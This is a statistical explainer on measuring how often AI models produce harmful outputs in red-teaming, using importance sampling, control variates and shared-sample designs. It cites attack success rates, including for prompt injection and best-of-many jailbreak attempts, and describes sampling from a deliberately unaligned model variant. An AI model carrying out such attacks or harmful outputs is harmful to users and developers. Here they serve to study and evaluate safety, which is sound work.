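# Estimating several harm rates from one red-teaming budget: importance sampling, control variates and the conditions for an unbiased shared sample

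## Harm rates, target distributions and the two sampling methods

Red teaming means probing an AI model for behaviour that its developer wants to prevent, such as helping with a cyberattack, encouraging self-harm or disclosing personal data. A red team of people, other models or both sends the model prompts and collects the outputs. A judge then decides whether each output is harmful. The judge may be a human reader or a judge model, which is a classifier or language model.

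Much red teaming only looks for examples, since one harmful output is enough to prove that a weakness exists. Developers deciding on a release often also want to know how common the weakness is. For that they need a harm rate, which is the probability that one trial from a stated distribution of prompts ends in a given kind of harmful output. This distribution is called the target distribution, and it could be, for instance, the prompts that users will send after release.

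Harm rates are hard to measure because many important harms are rare in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. This method can detect harms that occur a few times in 100,000 replies, but they point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest skewing the sample towards conversations where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the bias this introduces.

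In importance sampling, the red team draws its test prompts from a distribution it chooses, called the proposal, and reweights the results to reflect the target distribution. Control variates reduce error in another way, by using a quantity whose true average the team already knows to correct for chance variation in the sample. Both methods come from Monte Carlo, the practice of computing averages from random samples. Uribe's lecture slides list control variates among the methods "using things we know" and importance sampling among those "using auxiliary densities". A red team can apply both to a shared sample, which is one set of responses used to estimate several harm rates.

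### What a harm rate refers to

A statement such as "2% of attacks succeeded" describes one batch of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such an attack success rate matters mainly as an estimate of a population quantity, and that comparing two success rates means comparing the population quantities they estimate. They draw an analogy to clinical trials, where survival among the enrolled patients matters as evidence about patients in general, and where nobody would compare two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

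For red teaming, they define the population quantity by a criterion for harmful output, a distribution over harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources and information. Changing any of these changes the quantity, even if the model stays the same. Kaur (2026) likewise says in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that harm rates in general are not a property of the model alone. For a rate that describes expected use, the distribution has to cover everything users send, nearly all of which is harmless. So a harm rate has no definite value until someone fixes the target distribution, what counts as one trial, and the success criterion.

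The choice of target distribution can move a rate by a factor of a thousand. Williams and colleagues list, for the model GPT-5.4, the rate of several harms in ChatGPT traffic beside the rate on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test set of real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave:

| Harm | ChatGPT traffic, per 100,000 replies | Challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 39.0 | 5.7% |
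| Violence | 13.7 | 16.9% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0.0% |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 1.3% |

The violence rate is about 1,200 times higher on the challenging prompts than in traffic, and the self-harm rate is about 350 times higher. No single conversion factor could turn the test-set rates into traffic rates, because even the order of the categories changes: hate is nearly three times as common as violence in traffic but a third as common on the test set. Non-violent wrongdoing does not show up on the test set at all. These differences are not a defect in the challenging prompts, since OpenAI describes them in the model's system card as deliberately difficult and unrepresentative of average traffic. The traffic column leaves out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and users who do not allow their data to be used for improving models. *Choosing Where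 and How to Moderate* (2026) similarly warns against projecting rates from harm-enriched benchmarks onto production. In that paper, a replay of 150,454 real inputs gave harmful responses in about 0.08% of cases, as graded by an automatic judge.

Kaur makes the general point that finding no harm in a test on one distribution puts no upper limit on the harm rate in deployment, unless some assumption links the test distribution to the deployment distribution. All the harm might come from prompts that the test almost never samples but users send constantly. Importance sampling links the two distributions if the team knows how likely each prompt is under both.

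The definition of a trial matters just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which a new attack had a success rate of 0.89 and an established one 0.31 on the same model. The original researchers scored the established attack on one response per prompt. For the new attack, they generated 392 responses per prompt, used a scoring model to pick the most promising, and had the judge assess only that one. So the 0.89 roughly estimates the probability that at least one of 392 responses is harmful. On that measure, a prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful response per try reaches 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. Because the two rates measure different quantities, they cannot show which attack is more effective.

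There is also no formula for converting a one-shot rate into a best-of-many rate. A prompt with probability θ of harm per independent try yields at least one harmful response in N tries with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^N. The overall rate is the average of this expression across prompts, so it depends on how θ varies across them, whereas the one-shot rate gives only the mean of θ. With a mean of 1%, the best-of-392 rate is 98% if every prompt has θ = 0.01, but 1% if one prompt in a hundred always produces harm and the others never do.

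Real models are closer to the spread-out case than their one-shot scores suggest. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model always picked the most likely next token, 1.6% of the requests produced harm. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% produced harm at least once. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the weaker of two attacks at one attempt had become the stronger by 15 attempts.

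A best-of-many rate suits a determined attacker who can retry freely, while a one-shot rate suits an ordinary user who reads one reply. Problems arise when a reader mistakes one for the other. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an estimated 8.5% success rate within 15 attempts for attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts are independent, 8.5% within 15 attempts is compatible with an average rate per attempt anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%, depending on how unevenly the risk is spread across scenarios.

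Sometimes a disclosure mixes two trial units, and readers can't calculate the more useful rate. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful responses for 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. The evaluators had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number that were harmful. If a prompt counted when at least one of its five responses was harmful, then between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per response.

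A harm rate also depends on the criterion for harm. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automatic evaluators on the same outputs. Of 520 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one classifier labelled 1.9% as harmful and another 7.7%, while a human annotator with written guidelines labelled 5.0%. The two classifiers also led to different conclusions about whether this model was safer than its predecessor. With a judge that scored harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as harmful and 1.3% when only a 5 did. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not define harm.

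Some of these gaps are plain mistakes. The classifier with the 7.7% figure flagged 32 responses that were apparently refusals, mostly of requests to make bombs or other weapons. Other gaps reflect a real difference over what counts as harm, such as whether an obviously absurd fake news story qualifies. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the two kinds of gap by distinguishing the true criterion for harm from the judge that stands in for it. The criterion defines the harm rate, and a judge's departures from the criterion are measurement error. This error is described by the true-positive rate (the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless outputs that it flags), and it can bias an estimate even when the sampling is faultless.

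### Three harms and 3,000 responses

In an invented example, a model's expected prompts fall into four strata, which are groups with known shares of the target distribution. Ordinary prompts make up 97%. Prompts about hacking, prompts from users in distress and prompts asking about private individuals make up 1% each. The red team wants to estimate the rates of three harms: dangerous cyber help, encouragement of self-harm, and leaks of personal data. One trial is one prompt with one response, and for now the judge is assumed to make no mistakes.

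| Stratum | Target share | P(cyber help) | P(self-harm) | P(data leak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.97 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hacking | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Distress | 0.01 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Private individuals | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Each true rate is therefore 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.97 × 0.00001 = 0.0005097, or about 51 harmful outputs per 100,000 trials. The red team knows only the shares and has a budget of 3,000 responses.

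Suppose it draws all 3,000 prompts straight from the target distribution and reports the fraction of responses that are harmful. On average it will see 1.5 harmful outputs of each kind. For any one harm there is a 22% chance that it sees none, and there is a slightly better than even chance that at least one of the three estimates is zero.

This procedure is nevertheless unbiased. The bias of an estimate is the difference between its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure and the true value. Here it is zero, because runs with no harmful outputs balance runs with three or four. The weakness is the variance, the average squared distance between the estimate and its own average. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.00041 here, four fifths of the rate itself. An estimate's mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so accepting a small bias can be worthwhile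 if it greatly reduces the variance, as long as someone has checked that the bias is small.

People often confuse unbiased estimates with consistent ones. An unbiased estimate is right on average at any sample size, whereas a consistent one converges to the true value as the sample grows but may be biased at every finite size. Williams and colleagues estimate a harm rate from K harmful replies out of N as (K + ½)/(N + 1) instead of K/N, so that a category with no hits does not get a rate of exactly zero. This estimate is consistent but biased. If the true rate is 0.0005097, it overstates the rate by 0.14% on average with 700,000 replies, roughly the size of their GPT-5.4 sample, and by 33% with 3,000. Consistency does not rule out a large bias in a small sample, so when a red team has a small budget, it helps to check whether a correction is also unbiased.

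### Importance sampling in one line

The hits are scarce because 97% of the budget goes to prompts that almost never cause harm. Suppose the red team instead takes 750 prompts from each stratum, choosing within a stratum in the same proportions as users would. It now expects about 37.5 harmful outputs of each kind. The raw fraction of hits, however, is about 0.0125 per harm, roughly 25 times the true rate, because the test has made each special stratum 25 times too common. The cure follows from an identity:

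Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · h(x)

Here x runs over all possible trials, h(x) is 1 if the trial ends in the harm and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the trial's probability under the target distribution, and q(x) is its probability under the proposal. The left side is the harm rate. The right side is an average over draws from the proposal, with each harmful result weighted by p(x)/q(x), the importance weight. If a trial is 25 times as likely under the proposal as under the target distribution, each occurrence counts for 1/25.

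A trial consists of a prompt and a response, but its weight depends only on the prompt. The same model writes the response under both distributions, so the response's probability given the prompt cancels from the ratio. With the sampling just described, the weight is the stratum's share of the target distribution divided by its share of the sample, which is 0.97/0.25 = 3.88 for an ordinary prompt and 0.01/0.25 = 0.04 for a special one. The team can therefore compute the weights without access to the model's internals.

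If the judge finds 38 cases of cyber help, all in the hacking stratum, the raw fraction is 38/3,000 = 0.0127 and the weighted estimate is 38 × 0.04/3,000 = 0.000507. Over repeated samples, the weighted estimate averages 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.00001 × 3.88 = 0.0005097, which is exactly the true rate. Its standard deviation is about 0.00014, down from 0.00041. A weight depends on how the team picked the prompt, not on which harm the team is counting, so the same weights work for self-harm and data leaks, and one sample can give all three rates. Dividing the budget equally among the strata is simple but not necessarily the best design.

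In more than 99% of repetitions, no ordinary prompt leads to cyber help, and the estimates from those runs average 0.0005, which is slightly too low. In the remaining runs, a single such prompt adds 3.88/3,000, or about 0.0013, which more than triples the usual estimate. These rare overestimates exactly offset the usual shortfall, so the procedure is unbiased even though any one run can be well off.

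All of this depends on support, the set of items to which a distribution gives positive probability. Angell and colleagues, who apply the identity to responses to a single fixed prompt, require that the proposal be able to produce every output that the target model can produce. Under this condition, the estimate is unbiased and consistent. A harm rate needs only a weaker condition. The proposal must give positive probability to every trial that can end in harm, but it can omit the others because they add nothing to the sum. If a red team skipped the ordinary stratum, its estimate would approach 0.0005 and miss 2% of the true rate, which seems tolerable. But if ordinary prompts caused harm once in 1,000 trials instead of once in 100,000, skipping them would miss about two thirds of the true rate, and the red team could not detect the error from the sample.

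AI security research already uses this kind of weighting. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a survey of vulnerabilities in "skills" (add-on packages for AI agents), oversampled skills with bundled scripts, which made up 11.5% of the population but 40% of the sample. To recover population figures, it gave each skill with scripts a weight of 0.115/0.40 = 0.29 and each skill without them a weight of 0.885/0.60 = 1.48. The survey also sampled evenly from two marketplaces of unequal size, computed a second set of weights to correct for this, and multiplied the two weights for each skill. The product is the correct weight if scripts are equally common in both marketplaces and also equally common in the samples drawn from them. Otherwise, the weights must be calculated from the share of each combination of marketplace and script status.

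### A control variate in one line

Importance sampling changes which prompts the team draws. A control variate leaves the draws alone and adjusts the estimate afterwards. It is a quantity c that the team measures on every draw and whose average under the target distribution it already knows. For draws from the target distribution the simplest version is:

estimate = (sample average of h) − β × (sample average of c − known average of c)

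If the sample happens to contain too much of something correlated with harm, the formula subtracts a corresponding amount, scaled by β.

Suppose the team that draws 3,000 prompts from the target distribution sets c to 1 for a hacking prompt and 0 otherwise. The known average of c is 0.01, so the team expects 30 hacking prompts. If it gets 36, and two of the 3,000 responses give dangerous cyber help, the raw estimate is 2/3,000 = 0.00067. The surplus share of hacking prompts is 0.012 − 0.010 = 0.002. With β = 0.05, the correction is 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001, and the corrected estimate is 0.00067 − 0.0001 = 0.00057. The surplus averages zero over many repetitions, so the correction adds no bias for any β chosen before the team sees the data, though a poor choice makes the estimate less precise.

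Even the best β removes only about 5% of the variance here. Most of the variance comes from which hacking prompts lead to harmful responses, and the stratum label can't predict that. A control variate that correlated more strongly with harm would be more useful. *Variance Reduction Techniques*, a textbook chapter on simulation, notes that exploiting specific features of a problem reduces variance more than applying generic methods does.

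The known average must also be correct for the current target distribution. Suppose that hacking prompts have grown to 1.2% of traffic, at the expense of ordinary ones, while the team still uses 1%. The true rate of cyber help is then about 0.00061. The formula subtracts the effect of this growth as if it were sampling error, so as the team collects more responses, the estimate converges to 0.00051, the rate for the old traffic. Importance weights based on the old shares would give the same wrong figure.

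## Designing one sample of prompts for several harm rates

The best division of the budget among the four strata depends on which errors the team most wants to reduce, and it may not be an equal one. Dividing each estimate's standard deviation by the true rate gives the relative standard error, which can be compared across harms. In the example with three harms and 3,000 responses, the relative standard error is 81% for direct sampling and 27.1% for equal strata. These figures and those below assume that each draw picks its stratum at random. Fixing the number of prompts per stratum in advance reduces the error slightly, to 27.0% for equal strata.

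### The best proposal for one rate

Suppose first that the team wants only one harm rate, μ. With h(x), p(x) and q(x) as before, the weighted estimate from n independent draws has variance

(1/n) × [Σ p(x)² h(x)² / q(x) − μ²]

Only the sum depends on the proposal. It is the average, over draws from q, of the square of p(x)h(x)/q(x). LLorente and Martino (2026), in the survey *Optimality in importance sampling*, minimise it with Jensen's inequality, which in this case means that the average of a square is at least the square of the average. Since p(x)h(x)/q(x) averages μ under every valid proposal, the sum cannot fall below μ². It equals μ² only if p(x)h(x)/q(x) is the same for every draw, so the best proposal is

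q(x) proportional to p(x) h(x)

This proposal draws only harmful trials, in proportion to their probability under the target distribution. The estimate then has zero variance, so a single draw would give the exact rate. Nobody can use this proposal, because turning p(x)h(x) into probabilities means dividing by its sum, which is μ, the rate being estimated. But a practical proposal should come as close to it as the team's knowledge allows.

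A red team controls only the prompt, and the model produces the response. If prompt s leads to harm with probability θ(s), the sum becomes Σ p(s)² θ(s)/q(s), and the same argument gives a best proposal proportional to p(s)√θ(s). Because of the square root, a prompt that is 100 times as risky as another should be oversampled only 10 times as much. The variance no longer reaches zero, because the team can't control whether a risky prompt leads to harm on a particular try.

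A team that knows the risks only by stratum can apply the same rule to whole strata. Each stratum's share of the sample is then proportional to its target share times the square root of its harm probability. For dangerous cyber help, this product is 0.97 × √0.00001 = 0.00307 for the ordinary stratum and 0.01 × √0.05 = 0.00224 for the hacking stratum. The best design therefore takes 57.8% of its prompts from the ordinary stratum, 42.2% from the hacking stratum and none from the other two. With all 3,000 responses, its estimate has a relative standard error of 18.9%.

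More than half the sample goes to ordinary prompts, although they account for only 2% of the harm, because a harmful response to an ordinary prompt carries a much larger weight than one to a hacking prompt. The estimate therefore changes a lot depending on whether the sample includes such a response. Sampling more ordinary prompts reduces the weight of each.

The same design never draws a prompt from a user in distress, so its self-harm estimate converges to 0.0000097, which is 98% too low. Less extreme designs have a milder version of this problem. A proposal can't be proportional to p(x)h₁(x) and p(x)h₂(x) at once unless the two harms occur in the same trials. Beh and Morio (2026) explain in *Optimal Importance Sampling Densities for Estimating Several Expectations at Once* that the best shared proposal depends on the error criterion, the rule the team uses to combine the separate errors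 into one number.

### Adding up the variances

A natural criterion is a weighted sum of the variances, with weights that express how much each rate matters. Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and Morio (2022) adopt it in *Efficient estimation of multiple expectations with the same sample*. For equal weights, LLorente and Martino derive the best proposal by the argument they used for one rate. Adding up the K variances puts h₁(x)² + … + h_K(x)² where h(x)² stood, so the minimum is at

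q(x) proportional to p(x) × √(h₁(x)² + … + h_K(x)²)

The square root is the length (norm) of the vector that lists which harms occurred. A trial with no harm therefore gets probability zero, and a trial with two harms gets √2 times the probability it would get with one, because it contributes to two estimates. When the team chooses only prompts, the expression under the root becomes θ₁(s) + … + θ_K(s), the sum of the prompt's harm probabilities. If the harms differ in importance, the team multiplies each term by that harm's weight.

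In the running example, the ordinary stratum has a score of 0.97 × √0.00003 = 0.00531, since ordinary prompts can cause any of the three harms. Each special stratum has a score of 0.00224, as before. Dividing each score by the total gives a share of 0.442 for ordinary prompts and 0.186 for each special stratum. The relative standard error falls to 24.8% for every harm. Direct sampling would need about 32,000 responses to match that error.

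The result is even across harms only because the three true rates are equal. Suppose data leaks were ten times rarer in every stratum, with a true rate of about 5 per 100,000 instead of 51. The variance of the leak estimate would then be small in absolute terms however the team allocated the sample, so it would contribute little to the variance-sum criterion. The private-individuals stratum would therefore get only 7% of the sample, and the leak estimate would have a relative standard error above 100%.

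A team that cares about relative errors can divide each variance by the square of the true rate before adding the results, or it can minimise the largest relative error. The table compares these designs for the version with rarer leaks. The last row shows an equal mixture of the best designs for each harm alone.

| Design | Ordinary | Hacking and distress, each | Private individuals | Error for cyber help and self-harm, each | Error for data leaks |
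|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of variances | 0.462 | 0.232 | 0.073 | 23.1% | 106.5% |
| Smallest sum of squared relative errors | 0.479 | 0.101 | 0.319 | 29.7% | 67.3% |
| Smallest worst relative error | 0.558 | 0.018 | 0.406 | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| Equal mixture of single-harm designs | 0.578 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 25.7% | 81.5% |

Minimising the worst error seems a poor choice here. Compared with the second row, it lowers the error of the leak estimate by 6 percentage points but doubles the error of the other two estimates. The leak rate is so hard to estimate that even using the entire budget on it would only reduce its error to 60%.

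Relative criteria also depend on the unknown rates. If the developer plans to compare each rate with a release threshold, it may make more sense to divide each error by that threshold, which the developer knows beforehand. A harm whose rate is far below its threshold then needs less precision than one whose rate is close to it.

### Limiting the worst relative error

Beh and Morio solve the worst-case problem for proposals that can be any distribution over trials. The best one is proportional to

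p(x) × √(w₁h₁(x)²/μ₁² + … + w_K h_K(x)²/μ_K²)

where μ_k is the rate of harm k and the weights w are non-negative and add up to one. To find the weights, they maximise the average of this square root under the target distribution. This average is a concave function of the weights, meaning that it has no misleading local peaks. At the optimum, every harm with a positive weight has the same relative error, and no other harm has a larger one.

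When the harms never occur together, the solution is a proposal that draws a fraction 1/K of its trials from those that show each of the K harms. With n draws, the squared relative error of each estimated rate is then (K − 1)/n, however rare the harms are. For example, three harms and 3,000 draws would give a relative error of 2.6%. If the harms overlap, the equal mixture still guarantees a squared relative error of at most (K − 1)/n.

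Beh and Morio tested this on two events with probabilities of 0.00135 and 0.0000317, varying how much they overlapped. The equal mixture's worst-case variance was always within 0.014% of the best possible. Worst-case variance was 30 to 43 times higher with the variance-sum proposal, because it rarely produced the rarer event, and about 30,000 times higher with direct sampling. The number of draws needed for the same accuracy rises by the same factors.

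The gap between 2.6% and the running example's 24.8% arises because the theorem's equal mixture draws harmful trials directly, while the red team can only draw prompts that sometimes lead to harm. In this situation, the red team also can't assume that an equal split among its per-harm proposals is nearly the best worst-case design. In the last row of the table, where leaks are rarer, the equal split has a worst error of 81.5%, against an optimum of 61.2%.

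### One proposal per harm and the Owen–Zhou bound

Mixing per-harm proposals also lets specialists design a proposal for each harm separately. The team can draw a fraction α_k of the shared sample from the k-th proposal, q_k, which makes the combined proposal q(x) = α₁q₁(x) + … + α_K q_K(x). Every draw gets the weight p(x)/q(x), regardless of which component produced it.

Draws meant for other harms might spoil an estimate that a specialist proposal would have made very precise. In 2000, Art Owen and Yi Zhou proved that using the component densities as control variates can prevent this. A component's density is the probability it gives to a drawn item. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) restates and proves the result.

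It works because the ratio q_k(x)/q(x) has a known average. Under the mixture, its average is Σ q(x) · q_k(x)/q(x) = Σ q_k(x) = 1, since probabilities add up to one. The team can therefore use it as a control variate for harm k:

estimate = average of [p(x)h_k(x) − β q_k(x)] / q(x) + β

As before, the estimate is unbiased if the team fixes β in advance and the mixture covers every trial that can end in harm k. Now set β to the true rate μ_k. The variance per draw becomes Σ [p(x)h_k(x) − μ_k q_k(x)]²/q(x). The mixture gives every trial at least α_k times the probability that q_k gives it, so replacing q(x) by α_k q_k(x) in the denominator can only increase the sum. The result is

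variance of the estimate ≤ σ_k² / (n α_k)

where σ_k² is the variance per draw when the team samples from q_k alone. The right-hand side is what a separate study of harm k would achieve with nα_k draws, exactly its share of the budget. The other components may be terrible for harm k, but they can't make the estimate worse than that. The team doesn't know μ_k, but the best β does at least as well as β = μ_k, and a later section deals with estimating it by regression. If the team uses all the component densities as control variates, the bound holds for whichever component happens to be best for each harm, even if nobody knows which one it is.

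In the original running example, the error bound for an equal mixture of the three single-harm designs is 32.8%, which is the error of a separate study with 1,000 draws. The mixture's error is below this bound even without control variates, at 25.7%. Using the component densities as control variates with the best coefficients lowers the error to 25.4%.

The control variates bring only a small improvement because, without them, the bound on the variance grows by just (1/α_k − 1)μ_k²/n, which is tiny compared with the variance of most rare-event estimates. In the example, this term raises the bound from 32.8% to 32.9%. He and Owen point out that the term becomes important when a component is so good that its relative error stays bounded as the event gets rarer. A red team that can only choose prompts will seldom have such a component.

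The method also requires the team to compute the probability of each drawn item under every component. This is easy for strata but can become unmanageable for long interactions, as Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) found when estimating crash rates in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*. If a test picks one of ten proposals at every time step, each sequence of choices is a separate component. A ten-second driving scenario with ten steps per second has 10^102 components, far too many for a regression. A red team that chose among three tactics at each of ten conversation turns would have 59,049. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by building control variates only from the few critical moments in each scenario. In simulated overtaking, this made the evaluation about ten times as efficient as their earlier importance-sampling method.

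### Finding the mixture weights

Equal weights are sensible for a few components, but with dozens of them most of the sample may go to useless ones. He and Owen show that the variance is a convex function of the mixture weights α, because α appears in it only through the mixture probability in the denominator, and one divided by a positive linear function is convex. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, so standard optimisation methods can find the best weights. For a slightly modified version of the estimate, the variance is convex in the weights and the control-variate coefficients together.

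With several harms, the weighted sum of the variances and the largest weighted variance are both still convex, so the team can optimise one set of weights for all the rates.

The variance itself is unknown, but a pilot sample can estimate it. If the pilot draws come from a mixture q′, then for one harm without control variates the average of

[p(x)h(x)]² / [q(x) q′(x)]

over those draws is an unbiased estimate of the part of the variance that depends on the new mixture q. The team can evaluate this expression for any candidate weights without querying the model again. It picks the weights that minimise the estimate and draws a new sample for the final result.

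He and Owen tried this on a rare event with a probability of about 0.000067, spread over eight separate regions. Their mixture had 109 components, most of them poor guesses about where or how widely to sample. Weighting the components equally reduced the variance by a factor of 65 compared with direct sampling. Estimating the weights from 10,000 pilot draws raised the factor to 1,664. Adding control variates raised it to 1,677, so nearly all of the improvement over equal weighting came from the estimated weights.

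Optimised weights can be too small, especially if the pilot missed something. To prevent this, He and Owen set a minimum weight ε for every component. They show that this multiplies the best achievable variance by at most (1 − ε(J − m))/(1 − εJ), where J is the number of components and m is the number that would otherwise fall below the minimum. For four components, a 5% minimum and one component below it, the variance increases by at most 6.25%.

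Demange-Chryst and colleagues go further and learn the components as well as their weights. Their algorithm starts with a batch drawn from the target distribution and then repeats four steps:

1. Fit one bell-shaped proposal to each quantity, using all the draws so far to approximate the ideal p(x)h_k(x).
2. Choose the mixture weights by minimising the estimated sum of variances.
3. Draw a new batch from the mixture.
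4. Use this batch to estimate a control-variate coefficient for each quantity.

The algorithm stops improving the proposal when another batch would reduce precision, by shrinking the final sample, more than the better proposal would increase it. It also stops once it has used half the budget. It then freezes all the settings and computes the estimates from a fresh sample, which makes them unbiased even though the earlier steps reuse data and rely on approximations.

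The experiments used 20,000 function evaluations in total and 200 repetitions. For the first ten even moments of a normal distribution, the weighted sum of variances fell from 12.8 with direct sampling to 0.0016. This somewhat overstates the method's benefit, since the criterion used the true values as weights. In an engineering problem, the summed variance of six sensitivity measures fell by a factor of about 15.

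A red team would have to change the first step, because 2,000 prompts from the target distribution would produce only about one harmful output of each kind in the running example, far too few to fit a proposal. Demange-Chryst and colleagues leave small failure probabilities to future work. Starting from strata that the team already suspects of producing harmful outputs would be more practical.

Pilots also use up budget that could have gone to the final sample. In one set of tests, Beh and Morio estimated the probabilities of several ranges of a model's output, some common and some extremely rare. The pilot produced almost perfect weights, but the proposals available for sampling were cruder than the ideal ones. When the budget used by the pilot and the search for proposals was included, the method beat direct sampling in only one of eight settings. Direct sampling performs well when some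 of the outcomes are common, but harms are usually rare in ordinary use.

### A safe component to keep the weights bounded

A proposal aimed at harm can give some everyday prompts almost no probability. Suppose an attack generator produces a certain harmless-looking question 1,000 times less often than users do. If that question appears once in a sample of 3,000 prompts and leads to harm, it adds 1,000/3,000 to the estimated harm rate, bringing it to at least 33%. Such estimates are useless in practice, even if the procedure is unbiased.

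The usual protection is to include the target distribution as one component of the mixture, often called the defensive component. If it has weight α₁, the proposal gives every item at least α₁ times its target probability, so no importance weight can exceed 1/α₁. With α₁ = 10%, the largest possible importance weight is 10, and the surprising question adds at most 0.0033. Beh and Morio used a defensive component of 5% in their tests with pilot samples.

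The safe component also ensures that the proposal covers every prompt users might send, including those that nobody thought of as risky, but it guarantees only modest precision for them. With a 10% safe component, the variance bound given by He and Owen is about the variance of direct sampling with a tenth of the budget. In the running example that would be 300 prompts, far too few to measure rare harms.

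A safe component adds little error when the rest of the design is good. Adding a 10% safe component to the variance-sum design in the running example raises the relative standard error from 24.8% to 24.9%. That design hardly needs it, because sampling within strata in the same proportions as users already keeps every weight below 2.2. A team that generates its prompts with an attack model has no such bound on its weights.

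### Shared and separate budgets

The alternative to a shared sample is to divide the budget and run a separate study for each harm. The comparison below uses the original example with three equally common harms.

| Design, 3,000 responses in total | Share of ordinary prompts | Share of each special stratum | Relative standard error per harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 0.97 | 0.01 | 81% |
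| Equal strata | 0.25 | 0.25 | 27.1% |
| Smallest sum of variances | 0.442 | 0.186 | 24.8% |
| Three separate optimal studies of 1,000 | 0.578 | 0.422 for the study's own harm, otherwise 0 | 32.8% |
| Equal mixture of those three designs | 0.578 | 0.141 | 25.7% |

The last two rows use the same numbers of prompts from each stratum on average. They differ only because the shared sample counts every response towards all three rates. Each separate study has about 578 ordinary prompts, while each estimate from the shared sample draws on all 1,735. The separate studies would need about 60% more responses to match the shared sample.

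Demange-Chryst and colleagues found a larger advantage when estimating 100 averages. Separate samples of 200 draws each had a summed variance of 0.000131. A plain shared mixture reduced this to 0.000061, and their full algorithm reduced it to 0.0000044. The problem suited sharing because the 100 averages were of the same function under 100 similar input distributions. Different harms usually have less in common than these averages did. The closest red-teaming equivalent would be estimating one harm rate for 100 user populations, where almost every response is informative about every rate.

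If the studies have nothing in common, sharing a sample gains nothing. Suppose ordinary prompts never caused harm, and the team knew this. Each study would then draw only from its own special stratum, and no response would help estimate a second rate. Three separate studies would have a relative standard error of 13.8%, and a shared sample drawn from an equal mixture would have one of 14.0%. The small difference comes from an extra term, which can be removed by using the Owen–Zhou control variates or by fixing the number of prompts from each stratum.

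Separate studies can have a larger advantage when judging is the main expense. A shared sample of 3,000 responses requires 9,000 judgements if someone has to check each response for all three harms, whereas the separate studies require 3,000. If the team can afford only 3,000 judgements, the shared sample shrinks to 1,000 responses and its error rises to 44.6%, compared with 32.8% for the separate studies. The expense of extra judgements matters much less with a cheap judge model than with human judges. Separate studies are also better when the harms need different kinds of trial, such as single replies for one and long conversations for another.

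All the optimised designs assume that the team roughly knows the harm probabilities in each stratum. If it overestimates or underestimates the risk of ordinary prompts by a factor of ten, the variance-sum design has an error of 29.0%, which is worse than equal strata. A small pilot would not correct the mistake, because 500 ordinary prompts have only about a 1.5% chance of producing a harmful output of any kind. If the team saw none, as is likely, and set the risk to zero, the formula would drop ordinary prompts and the estimates would be biased. When the risk of ordinary prompts is this uncertain, equal strata are a reasonable choice, since they need about 20% more responses to match the true optimum.

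## Sampling rare responses from a modified model

The designs so far cover only the choice of prompts, but even a well-chosen prompt may almost never lead to harm. If a prompt leads to harm once in 10,000 responses, estimating that probability with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million responses. A team that can run the model itself can instead draw responses from a modified version that is more prone to harm, and correct for the change with importance weights.

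### Multiplying prompt and response weights

Let p(y|s) be the probability that the deployed model gives response y to prompt s, and q(y|s) the probability that the modified model does. The weight of a trial is now

[p(s) / q(s)] × [p(y|s) / q(y|s)]

In the earlier designs, the second factor was always 1 because the deployed model wrote every response. Suppose the team draws hacking prompts 18.6% of the time instead of 1%, and the modified model is 20 times as likely as the deployed one to write a certain harmful response. That response gets a weight of (0.01/0.186) × (1/20) = 0.0027. Multiplying the two factors is exact because the response probabilities are conditional on the prompt. Averaging over responses gives each prompt's harm probability, and averaging over prompts then gives the harm rate.

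A good modified model has to do more than produce a lot of harm. For a single prompt, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts. With n responses, the squared relative standard error is

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the modified model's responses that are harmful, and D measures how unevenly the modification raises the probabilities of different harmful responses. For a harmful response y, let a(y) be its share of the deployed model's harmful responses and b(y) its share of the modified model's. D is the sum of a(y)²/b(y) over all harmful responses, minus 1. D is zero if the modification makes every harmful response more likely by the same factor.

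Suppose the modified model gives a harmful response half of the time to the prompt that leads the deployed model to harm once in 10,000 responses. If D is zero, 100 responses are enough for a relative error of 10%. But if plain instructions make up half of the deployed model's harmful responses and 98% of the modified model's, and instructions inside a story make up the rest, D is 11.8 and the team needs about 2,450 responses. If it draws only 100, it has a 37% chance of seeing no harmful story. The estimate is then about half the true rate, and the team can't detect the error from the sample, since the harmful responses in it can all have the same weight.

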